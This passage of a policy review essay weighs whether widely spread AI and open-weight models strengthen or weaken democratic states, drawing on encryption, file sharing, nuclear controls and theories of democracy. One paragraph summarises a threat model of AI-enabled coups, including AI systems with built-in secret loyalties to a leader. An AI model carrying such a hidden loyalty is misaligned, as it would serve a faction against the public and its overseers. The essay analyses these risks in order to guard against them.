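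The remaining channel is how citizens tell the government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models of individual citizens' preferences that could give opinions or even vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues think it might be reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it were right 99 percent of the time. Random errors in the other 1 percent would mostly cancel out among millions of voters, but if the errors all favored the same side, moving 1 percent of votes to that side would change the margin by two points, enough to decide a close election. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their votes would lose the dignity of taking part.

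Their remedies include:

- privacy technology, such as systems that analyse encrypted records without revealing them
- research into why AI systems decide as they do
- agencies in which people keep oversight of the AI
- new rules, including competition law, for private users of powerful AI
- platforms on which large numbers of citizens can deliberate
- rehearsing possible failures and trying out new institutions locally before a crisis.

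Most of these remedies would restrain a state that had become too strong. All three channels operate through the government's own offices, so the paper has much less on how a state might cope with powerful AI in everyone else's hands. Some of the remedies could make that harder, because technology that hides a dissident from the secret police will also hide a fraudster from the tax office. Bullock and colleagues recognize this and suggest lawful exceptions to privacy in defined circumstances, but don't explain how to impose them on somebody who runs their own software.

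### Whether private organisations would replace the state

In his own essays, Hammond explains more fully how the state might become too weak. He borrows from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when all their work could be contracted out. Coase answered that finding contractors, bargaining with them and checking their work costs money, so a company does a job itself when that is cheaper than arranging for someone else to do it. Hammond thinks similar costs determine how much governments do.

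AI lowers these costs. Private organisations benefit first, because they adopt new tools faster and constitutions restrict them less. They begin to offer better security, regulation and dispute resolution than governments do. Governments that are slow to adapt lose work, revenue and loyalty, until they retreat to a few core functions or break up.

The best evidence that monitoring costs affect the size of the state goes against this conclusion. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, as railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times, and found that cheaper monitoring made the bureaucracy grow. Hammond reports this finding but leaves open whether AI would have the same effect. Coase's reasoning allows for either outcome. Suppose a city spends $10 million a year on its own restaurant inspectors and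 would pay $12 million for a contractor, including the cost of checking the contractor's work. If AI halves both figures, the inspectors still cost less and the city keeps them. It would switch to the contractor only if AI cut the cost of contracting by over $2 million more than it cut the cost of employing inspectors. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, to see which contracted out more work.

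Hammond's main example of private takeover is Uber. In New York, according to the third essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, taxis went from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years, and customer ratings replaced much of the function of licensing. However, New York's taxi commission still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city froze the number of new ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay. Airports, which he describes as small surveillance states that travellers choose to enter, support his argument even less. Private contractors screened American passengers until Congress gave the job to a new federal agency after the attacks of September 2001. To support this step, he would need cases in which a private body took over the power to make rules and an elected government tried and failed to take it back.

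Hammond's argument about constitutional limits is better. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, so the police could not force a suspect to face a near-perfect AI lie detector. An employer, however, could analyse a secret recording of that person's face. American law already forbids employers to compel lie detector tests, but Hammond thinks such a law becomes unenforceable once employers need only a recording. Surveillance would therefore move into private hands. This would strengthen the state rather than weaken it if governments could buy the recordings or demand them by court order.

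In Hammond's scenario for the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and disputes move to private arbitration. AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that audits collapse. Regulators are overwhelmed, much as a website is when a denial-of-service attack floods it with requests. Hammond discussed such attacks on courts and regulators again in a later interview with Forethought, a research group. The overload is plausible, because AI makes a legal complaint almost free to write while a judge's hour costs as much as ever. Evidence for it would be a rise in filings and waiting times that persists even after courts try to stop it. Courts can charge higher fees, penalise frivolous claims or use AI to sort cases, though higher fees also keep out poor people with good claims.

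By the 2040s, in the same scenario, the United States survives as scattered small jurisdictions with private security and checkpoints. Other countries have become police states, Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with capable digital governments like Estonia's. Hammond describes this as what happens if the American government changes little or not at all, so a democracy that adapts could avoid it. His own argument against anarchism also counts against the scenario, because he holds that small independent jurisdictions are vulnerable to conquest and tend to merge, as they did when Europe's nation-states formed. He makes an exception for dramatic technological change, and would presumably say that AI qualifies. But then he needs to show that AI makes small territories easier to defend, and cheap drones and cyberattacks might make them harder to defend.

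Hammond considers open models an essential check on monopoly and does not oppose them. In his first essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, he imagines that everybody suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to it, line their walls with lead, or create an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. If dangerous AI abilities spread faster than defences, he expects pressure to create such an authority. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, the government adopted security measures that outlasted the fear, and it later turned some of them on domestic threats. He thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that the fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths within a year. In this way, dispersed AI could produce a despotic state without the state collapsing first.

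### Spreading AI as a check on power

Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak documents. AI that did their jobs would take away this check. (Workers' power to strike has a similar basis, and AI could weaken that as well.)

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader instead of the law, AI systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the best AI for planning, weapons and hacking. Wider access most directly addresses the third risk. It may also help with secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine a published model more closely than a hosted one. It does little about a military AI that openly obeys one person, whatever models citizens can run themselves. The paper recommends sharing powerful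 capabilities among several independent parties, which a country can do without publishing any model weights.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes the broader case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he includes governments, safety-minded companies and well-behaved AI systems. In the 1970s, hobbyists could take computing away from large institutions because computers were getting smaller. AI is getting bigger and more expensive, so Barak fears that power will become concentrated by default. He accepts that the risks are real. But there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when the National Security Agency was collecting data on a mass scale, and he thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He wants checks and balances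 in place from the start, because people who centralise power in an emergency may never give it back. (Barak wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and says the views are his own.)

Barak does not say how much dispersal would be enough. A few competing companies would satisfy his rule against monopoly, so his essay supports open-weight models only if competition among hosted models is too weak or can't last.

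The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing in 2025, expects AI to favour closed political systems. Two decades earlier, he had drawn a J-shaped curve that showed very open and very closed countries as stable and those in between as fragile. The early internet helped open societies by connecting citizens. Later, governments and companies with large stores of data learned to predict and influence what people do. Bremmer expects AI to make both open and closed countries more fragile at first. Then, as a few organisations gain control of the best models, he expects it to make autocracies more stable and gradually weaken democracies. He thinks the world can avoid this "only if decentralised open-source AI models end up on top". His example is volunteers in Taiwan who are building a civic model on an open model from DeepSeek, though he admits that open models also help people who mean harm.

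The Taiwanese volunteers depend on weights that a Chinese company published, but neither the company nor Beijing can now take them back. An opposition party that relies on a hosted model could lose access the week before an election. For Bremmer's purposes, it is an advantage that nobody can recall a published model.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warns that safety rules could concentrate power. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a proposal for government standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against all misuse, any more than they could a pen. In his view, the only way to stop misuse is to keep the public on a restricted service while a few people inside the companies have the full model. Those few can use it to build the next model faster, which extends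 their lead and gives everyone else who wants power a reason to steal the weights or take over the company. The licensing board might become the most powerful group of all, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

He would regulate uses instead. People who cause harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, he would secure the printers, which would be a smaller and less intrusive job than restricting all the world's computers. He cites the researcher Yo Shavit, who proposed monitoring AI chips but acknowledged that complete enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers".

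Howard claims both that nobody can stop models from spreading and that licensing would keep them in a few hands. Both can be true only if thieves and rich organisations get the full model and ordinary people don't. That could happen, but he mostly assumes it. He also said limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce because volunteers could train models over the internet, but that was premature because such training is still far from the frontier. Liability also won't deter an attacker who doesn't care about punishment.

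A more general difficulty is that publishing weights gives everyone the same model but not the same ability to use it. Suppose an interior ministry can run 100,000 copies and a civil liberties group can run 100. Publication gives the group a model it might not otherwise have had, but the ministry can still do a thousand times as much. Police states can also download the models and use them without an American company's permission. So for open models to protect democracy, a modest amount of AI has to be enough to expose or resist abuses by someone with far more. It may be enough to audit a budget or secure a newspaper's computers, but it is less likely to be enough to resist an army.

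### Whether published models lead to AI supplied by the state

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very capable model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them later that month. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and suspected that some of their supporters like them for that reason. He also called them "inherently decelerationist", saying that they discourage investment in AI. He wrote that one probable outcome was "full AI communism", in which the state supplies AI as public infrastructure. He said that when he was in government, people had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups would train models at a subsidy and give them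 away.

If Ball is right, publishing weights will let more people use AI but concentrate its production in the state. That should worry anybody who favours open models as a check on government, because a state that paid for every new model could decide which requests those models answer.

Ball did not think that K3 itself was very dangerous. He thought models of its ability made the world a bit more dangerous, though not noticeably, and that later ones would make a noticeable difference. Nor did he call for a ban. He expected the Trump administration to have its agencies issue warnings about Chinese models until regulated businesses stopped using them. If that worked, "ungovernable" would be an exaggeration, since a government could influence most commercial use of a model that it could not withdraw. (Ball's employer sells access to hosted models, which free ones undercut.)

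In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replied that "a commodity is not communism". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Private organisations supply some public goods, such as Linux, a free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Businesses make money from what they build on it. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself. In Stout's view, customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are much better, and if customers prefer the free ones, the frontier models weren't worth the price.

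Ball can reply that a frontier model may be valuable for only a short time. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and a free one matches it after five months, its owner must earn $200 million a month above running costs to break even by then. If the free model took fifteen months, the owner would need only $67 million a month. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, since programmers could build it in small pieces over decades, whereas a frontier training run needs a huge sum at the start.

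Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish K3. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that the company can still sell subscriptions and access through its own servers. Other companies that host K3 bring the model users whom Moonshot lacks the chips to serve. Within days of the release, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was too high. This is good evidence that private companies will publish strong models without state support, at least while they are trying to catch up, but it isn't evidence that anyone would pay for the most advanced models if free ones always followed within months.

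Stout wants policymakers to concentrate on companies that provide access to models, since these companies can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. Anthropic, for example, reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Access providers could also police published models when customers run them on rented servers. For models that people run at home, Stout's answer is mainly defensive. Free models running on billions of devices might detect phishing and other attacks, Stout argues, while a $200-a-month subscription will never protect that many devices.

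Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, agrees with Ball about investment but welcomes the result. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he explains that free models reduce the leading companies' profits and the value investors put on them, so they have less to spend on the next model. He thinks this gives society more time and leaves less power in a few companies, and that cheaper AI reaches more businesses. He thinks the remark about communism was mistaken.

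Even so, Lambert doesn't want the most capable model to be open. He would like hosted models to stay several months ahead, so that people can discover dangers while somebody can still withdraw access. He estimated that K3 had cut the lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, whereas Hammond had forecast a widening gap by around 2030. Lambert considers bans on digital products ineffective, especially against criminals. His case for open models depends on a more capable state, because he wants governments to urgently build up their ability to test models, on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

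### Where the two sides disagree

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Howard and Stout expect defenders to benefit at least as much as attackers when everyone has a model, while Hammond fears that attackers will benefit first. Stout thinks private investment will continue alongside free models, but Ball doubts it. Bremmer expects AI to strengthen closed states, and Hammond expects it to weaken liberal states relative to the rest of society. Both of these last two forecasts could come true, and democracies would then be in trouble at home and abroad.

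People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands from 1 to 2 percent and lower the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Anyone who thinks the dictatorship is more than ten times as bad as the attack should want the model published. Barak and Howard give great weight to the loss of liberty, while Bostrom gives more weight to catastrophes that no free society could survive. Each side also warns that the other's mistake would be permanent, since nobody can recall a published model, and citizens may be unable to remove a ruler who no longer needs their cooperation.

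Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. Lambert's delay before publication and the shared access that Davidson and colleagues recommend are two ways to avoid that choice. Shared access works only if the parties are really independent of one another. The delay works only if governments can test a model and fix the weaknesses it exposes before anyone can download an equally capable one, and Lambert calls even nine months a very short time.

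## How states controlled earlier technologies that spread

Lambert's proposal to hold the most capable models back for a while has a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption software. People could copy that software as freely as they now copy model weights. The record industry later fought file sharing, and governments have tried for eighty years to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. These efforts have had very different results.

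### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies had nearly all the good methods. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key that unscrambles it. This let strangers write to each other in secret without first meeting to agree on a key.

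In *Doomed to Repeat History*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) describe the political fight that followed. They worked for the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for encryption. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email and files. It was posted only on American sites but soon reached users abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, and a conviction would not have removed the copies people already had.

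American law at the time classed encryption software as a munition, and companies could rarely get permission to export anything with a key longer than 40 bits. A thousand computers each trying a million keys a second could test all of the roughly one trillion keys of that length in under 20 minutes, and each extra bit doubles the time. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus sold weakened versions of their products abroad. Companies that couldn't afford to make two versions sold the weak one at home as well.

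US export rules on encryption covered disks but not printed books. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook on cryptography, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed copies of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program from them. So the controls affected people who used whatever encryption came with their computer, but didn't stop anyone who looked for something better. That made them a poor way to catch criminals, though they probably helped intelligence agencies read ordinary foreign messages.

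In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given telephones strong encryption while letting the police listen when they had legal authority. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and combined the halves when the police needed them. Buying the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to order enough to make it the standard. Only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Later proposals for private firms to hold the keys also failed.

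The export rules also ran into the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a divided panel of judges held that source code written for people to read is protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The court later withdrew the opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before it did. Bernstein's victory therefore never became a binding precedent, and the panel's objections left room for a licensing law with clear criteria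 and quick review by a judge. (Weights, unlike source code, are not written for people to read.)

The US government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it lifted nearly all the remaining limits on commercial exports. One reason was that encryption was widely available abroad despite the controls. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries. But *Doomed to Repeat History* also describes years of lobbying by American companies, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the plan for government access to keys failed because the industry warned it would curb the growth of American technology firms. If that is right, the government gave up the policy because of its economic cost rather than because it was unable to enforce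 it. A state that cared less about exports might have kept its controls longer, although it still could not have got rid of PGP.

### How policing continued

The FBI received more money for its technical work after 1999. More importantly, Swire and Ahmad (2011) point out in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'* that the technology that hid the content of messages also produced a great deal of other evidence. Mobile phones recorded where suspects had been. Call and email records showed whom they knew, and banks, shops and advertisers kept files on everyone. Swire and Ahmad think the police would obviously not swap all this for the wiretaps and technology of 1990.

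The figures supported them at first. According to the Mercatus Center (2016), American investigators obtained 32,539 wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014, encountered encryption in 147 cases and failed to get past it in only 15. But in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, investigators encountered encryption in at least 525 of 1,735 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of those. The real numbers may be higher, because prosecutors had not sent reports on another 329 wiretaps.

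Much of the change probably came from convenience. PGP users had to install a program and persuade their friends to do the same, but in 2014 Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default, and popular messaging services adopted strong encryption around the same time. Judged by its first decade, the 2000 decision would have seemed to hinder the police very little. Published AI models are still hard for many people to run, so a first few years with few problems may be equally misleading.

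The police have adapted again by going after the services that criminals share. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that supplied many organised crime gangs, and read many of the messages in real time, according to Eurojust (2020), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, and courts had seized or frozen close to €900 million (Eurojust, *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests*, 2023).

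The result for ordinary people's liberty was mixed. People can now talk in private, but governments can learn far more about their movements and friendships than they could in 1990. The old controls also did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers into using weak "export-grade" keys left over from the controls, which by then took only hours to crack.

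### File sharing

Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index of which user had which song. Record companies sued, and the service closed in July 2001. Its successors, Gnutella and later BitTorrent, had no central index, so closing any one company did not stop the copying. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made firms liable if they encouraged their users to infringe copyright. The ruling put several firms out of business, but the software stayed in circulation.

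The industry then sued or threatened more than 30,000 individual Americans between 2003 and 2008. Surveys by the Pew Internet Project suggest this had some effect. The share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent at the end of that year, after the first lawsuits. Some users may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. By February 2004 the figure had risen to 18 percent, partly because paid downloads had arrived.

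Streaming had a more lasting effect on behaviour, because most listeners found a cheap or free legal service easier to use than pirated music. The American record industry reports that its revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to under $7 billion in 2014, then recovered to $17.7 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 figure is still about a third below the peak, though piracy was not the only cause of the fall. Meanwhile, search engines removed links, payment companies dropped pirate sites, and courts in many countries ordered internet providers to block them.

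None of this ended piracy. The tracking company MUSO, which sells its data to rights holders, counted 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024, mostly for television, films and publications. Video streaming had become more expensive and split among many subscriptions, and some viewers returned to piracy.

Copyright enforcement did real but limited harm to liberty. Families received frightening legal demands over a few songs. France passed a law in 2009 that let judges cut off repeat offenders' internet access, then abolished that penalty in 2013.

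A good legal service might also draw most users of open-weight models to hosted ones, where providers can watch for abuse. But it would not draw the users who matter most for security. Music listeners are happy to get the songs they want legally, but a hosted model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is useless to an attacker.

### Predictions that computing would dissolve the state

Hammond's forecast that the American state will shrink to scattered jurisdictions resembles an earlier one in *The Sovereign Individual* (Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1999), which predicted that microprocessors would "subvert and destroy the nation-state". Davidson, an investor, and Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, expected people with portable skills to earn their money online, beyond the reach of tax collectors. There would be "no cybertaxes", and governments would lose the ability to redistribute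 income on a large scale. They also expected the online economy to be the largest in the world by the 2010s.

Online business grew enormously, but governments kept collecting taxes. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts the average tax take of member countries at 32.9 percent of national income in 2000 and 34.1 percent in 2024, the highest on record. In the United States, it fell from 28.3 to 25.6 percent. Nearly half of the revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, and employers pay much of that directly to the government. Most people, however portable their skills, are still paid through a company or bank that a government can regulate.

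Kaza (1998), in *Will Computer Technology Liberate Individuals from the Nation-State*, reviewed the book favourably but warned that computers could also serve an authoritarian state. On this point his forecast was more accurate than the book's. Two decades later Goldsmith (2018), in *The Failure of Internet Freedom*, described the demise of America's long campaign for a global internet free of regulation and censorship.

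*Who Controls the Internet* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) explains that governments can usually enforce their laws online by putting pressure on intermediaries with staff or property in the country, without reaching the lawbreaker or the foreign website. These intermediaries include internet providers, search engines, banks and the local offices of foreign companies. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo protested that it could not tell where its users were, but it had a French subsidiary, and it gave way. Goldsmith wrote in the Financial Times that filtering by location, like any border control, "need not be perfect" to have the effect regulators want.

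Movius (2007), a communication scholar who reviewed the book, thinks it overstates the state's power and pays too little attention to the people who get around controls. She also notes that Yahoo removed the Nazi items for everyone instead of blocking only French users, so a French rule limited what Americans could buy, although the sales were legal in the United States. The method works just as well for a dictatorship. China's censors don't stop every skilled user, but they stop enough people to protect the Communist Party's monopoly on power.

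For AI, the thesis predicts that governments will be able to control hosted models, cloud providers, download sites and businesses that use AI openly fairly well. It gives much less reason to expect that they can control a person who already has the weights and a computer that can run them.

### Nuclear material

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of successful control. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and no terrorist group is known to have built one.

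Governments began by trying to control nuclear information as well as nuclear material. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category of secret information called Restricted Data. But knowledge of how to design a bomb still spread. In the mid-1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years, they had a design that the laboratory thought would work.

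They had no plutonium, though. The plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium are large and expensive, and other states can often detect them. International inspectors can measure quantities of plutonium, and they treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Even so, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Scarcity also explains only part of the successes. Germany and Japan could certainly have built bombs, but chose to rely on treaties and American protection. The controls restricted ordinary citizens' freedom very little, since hardly any of them have a reason to own plutonium.

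### What made control easier, and how AI compares

Four features account for much of the difference between these cases: whether the technology needs a scarce input, whether others can see people using it, whether users depend on an intermediary, and how many failures a government can tolerate.

| Technology | Scarce input | Visible use | Intermediaries | Tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
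| Encryption software | None | Hardly | Few at first, then phone makers and messaging services | Many |
| File sharing | None | Partly, since downloaders reveal their internet addresses | Internet providers, search engines, payment firms | Nearly all |
| Online trade | None | Mostly | Many, with local staff and assets | Most |
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Large plants and test explosions | A few specialised suppliers | Almost none |
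| Training a frontier model | Advanced chips | Large data centres | Chip makers and cloud companies | Depends on the model |
| Running a published model privately | Modest hardware for smaller models | Hardly | None after the download | Depends on the use |

Training a frontier model is the part of AI most like building a nuclear bomb, because it needs scarce equipment in large quantities. But the amount of plutonium a bomb needs hardly changes, while engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take fewer than 100 ten years later. Controlling chips is therefore more likely to delay a dangerous ability than to prevent it.

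Running a published model at home is closer to using PGP. The use is nearly invisible, but a fraudster still has to contact victims and move money. Criminals may prefer to buy a ready-made service rather than run a model themselves. If they do, the police can look for the AI equivalent of EncroChat.

How much failure a government can tolerate varies more among the harms from AI than it did between most of these older technologies. Stopping nine out of ten AI-assisted scams would be a very good result. The imperfect controls Goldsmith and Wu describe might be enough for that, but not for preventing a man-made pandemic. History is therefore fairly encouraging about fraud and other frequent, limited harms. For rare disasters, the only encouraging precedent is the control of nuclear technology, which depended on a material that nobody could copy.

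These cases can't settle the control claim, however. Even if each of the four features were either present or absent, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and there are only a handful of cases. No earlier case combines free copying with a need to prevent almost every failure, which is the combination that worries people most about published models. The cases also differed in other ways, including the strength of the industry lobby and whether a legal substitute existed, so nobody can say how much any one feature contributed.

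The choice of cases also affects how easy control looks. People remember controls that provoked a fight better than those that worked quietly. For instance, many colour photocopiers cannot copy banknotes because central banks got manufacturers to build in a check, which few owners ever notice. Including more examples like this would make control look easier, while adding illegal drugs, which have stayed widely available despite long prison sentences and intrusive policing, would make it look much harder.

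## What democracy has depended on in the past and whether AI removes it

The history of encryption, file sharing and nuclear weapons helps us judge whether democracies can control widely spread AI. To judge whether democracy can last if they cannot, we need a longer history, because it is hard to do so without some idea of what has sustained democracy so far.

States are about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. In 1800 no country was a democracy by the standards of Our World in Data, and almost everyone lived in a closed autocracy. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023) counts the countries that have held competitive elections in which at least all men could vote. Before 1848 only a few American states and Swiss cantons qualified. By 1914 about a fifth of independent countries did, though women could vote on equal terms in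 only four. The number reached 28 after the First World War, fell to 13 by 1940, and then rose until about 60 percent of countries were democracies in the early 2000s.

Less complete forms of self-government are much older. The political scientist David Stasavage finds that many early rulers had to govern with councils they did not control. This happened mostly in small states, where people could move away and the ruler relied on them to report what they had produced. Many of these councils disappeared as states grew and officials learned to measure harvests. So rulers have shared less power in the past when they became better at monitoring people, and AI is good at monitoring people.

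### How long democracy might last

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2021 that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries. He defines a "proper democracy" as a state whose most important figures are chosen, at least indirectly, in elections where much of the population can vote and the count is roughly accurate and gives votes roughly equal weight.

Garfinkel first takes an outside view, setting aside the details of democracy to look at how similar trends have turned out. Modern democracy has lasted two centuries, which is not very long. Democracy in ancient Greece also lasted only a couple of centuries. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends do last, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but Garfinkel thinks the record gives no grounds for strong optimism.

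A rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how long democracy will last, based on its 200-year record. If the present is a random moment in democracy's lifetime, democracy has about a 17 percent chance (200 in 1,200) of lasting another 1,000 years and an 80 percent chance of lasting another 50. Garfinkel does not use this rule, but his estimate for the next thousand years is close to the rule's. Democracy's track record alone therefore gives much less reason for pessimism about the next few decades, which matter most for decisions about AI.

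His second argument, about automation, builds on work by Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who described the narrow corridor. They argue that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from refusing them. Industry helped create both conditions. Voters can divide an estate among farmers fairly easily, but dividing a car factory would probably wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Refusing democracy also became riskier because workers in cities could gather in crowds, strike, or resist conscription. If machines did all the work, strikes would be useless, and automated police could control crowds. Most people would live on welfare payments, so they would have more reason to demand the property of the rich. The rich would also no longer gain anything from educating them.

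Garfinkel sees "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that the share of people living in proper democracies will be substantially lower in a thousand years than it is today. He assumes that at least a million people will still exist in some form and still largely govern themselves, so the estimate leaves out futures in which people are extinct or AI is in charge. His prediction is also much weaker than the claim that democracy cannot last, because it would come true if democracy merely became less common. He has said that nobody should treat the number as rigorous.

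One reader replied that Garfinkel gives a few examples of trends that reversed but doesn't count how many did, and that without a count the estimate should stay closer to 50–50. Garfinkel agreed that a database of long trends would be useful. It would be hard to build, because historians of early periods may have overlooked trends that soon faded. Another reader doubted there would be any period when machines did all the work and people were still in charge. If there were one, it might be short enough for democracy to survive out of habit. Garfinkel accepted that the length of this period matters a great deal.

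*If democracy retreats, what will it be replaced by?*, another response, questions whether democracy and dictatorship are the only options. People may care less about choosing their leaders than about whether the government takes their needs into account, and some other system might do that. Garfinkel agrees that a less democratic future need not be a dystopia, and points out that daily life in Hanoi does not feel like a catastrophe to most people there. But he notes that famines and massacres have been much more common under dictators. A ruler who can't lose office may look after people's needs for a while, but people have no good remedy if he stops.

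### Why democracy spread

Boix argues that democracy depended on the kind of worker employers needed. Early factories in Manchester replaced skilled craftsmen with unskilled workers, who were plentiful and cheap. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Inequality was high, and the rich would not risk letting everyone vote. The assembly line later created demand for workers who could read instructions and repair machines. In the American car industry, the average annual wage rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from elections. Since about 1980, computers have favoured highly educated workers, and inequality has risen again in many rich countries.

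The Manchester factories needed huge numbers of workers, yet most of those workers had no vote. Workers' political power therefore depends on how easily employers can replace each worker, as well as on how much labour employers need. If Boix is right, AI could weaken workers long before it does every job.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on how democracies arise and survive, describes a military explanation for the rise of democracy. Governments that wanted large armies had to persuade ordinary men to risk their lives, and offering them the vote was a credible way to do it. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and people who paid higher taxes demanded a say in return.

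National income also matters, at least for keeping democracy. In GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix estimates that a poor democracy has about a 6 percent chance of breaking down each year, and a very rich one almost none. At 6 percent a year, half of all poor democracies would fail within about 11 years. One explanation is that an extra dollar means less to someone who is already rich, so wealthy people in a rich country mind losing an election less.

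Finally, people may keep democracy because they believe in it. India was very poor for decades after independence and has remained a democracy with one interruption, in the 1970s. A democracy with a constant 6 percent risk of collapse each year would have less than a 5 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Boix thinks equality matters more than ideas such as toleration, but he doesn't rule out that such ideas also play a causal role. If ideas matter in their own right, democracy could outlive the conditions that first produced it.

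These causes are very hard to tell apart because factories, cities, schools, mass armies and incomes all grew during roughly the same century in Europe and North America. Boix finds that both income and equality are associated with democracy, even after he allows for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. But those adjustments don't account for everything else that changed within a country at the same time. There are also far fewer independent cases than countries, since many countries became democracies together after a world war or the collapse of the Soviet Union. Perhaps democracy spread partly because the United States and its allies won the world wars and the Cold War.

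### What advanced AI would do to each cause

Von Knebel asks whether each of these causes would survive large-scale automation. He also considers three advantages that may have helped democracies outcompete dictatorships: innovation, success in war and better use of information. The table shows his judgements, except for the last column, which is not his and covers what publishing model weights might change.

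| Possible support for democracy | Von Knebel's judgement | Possible effect of published models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Likely to continue or speed up | More businesses share in it |
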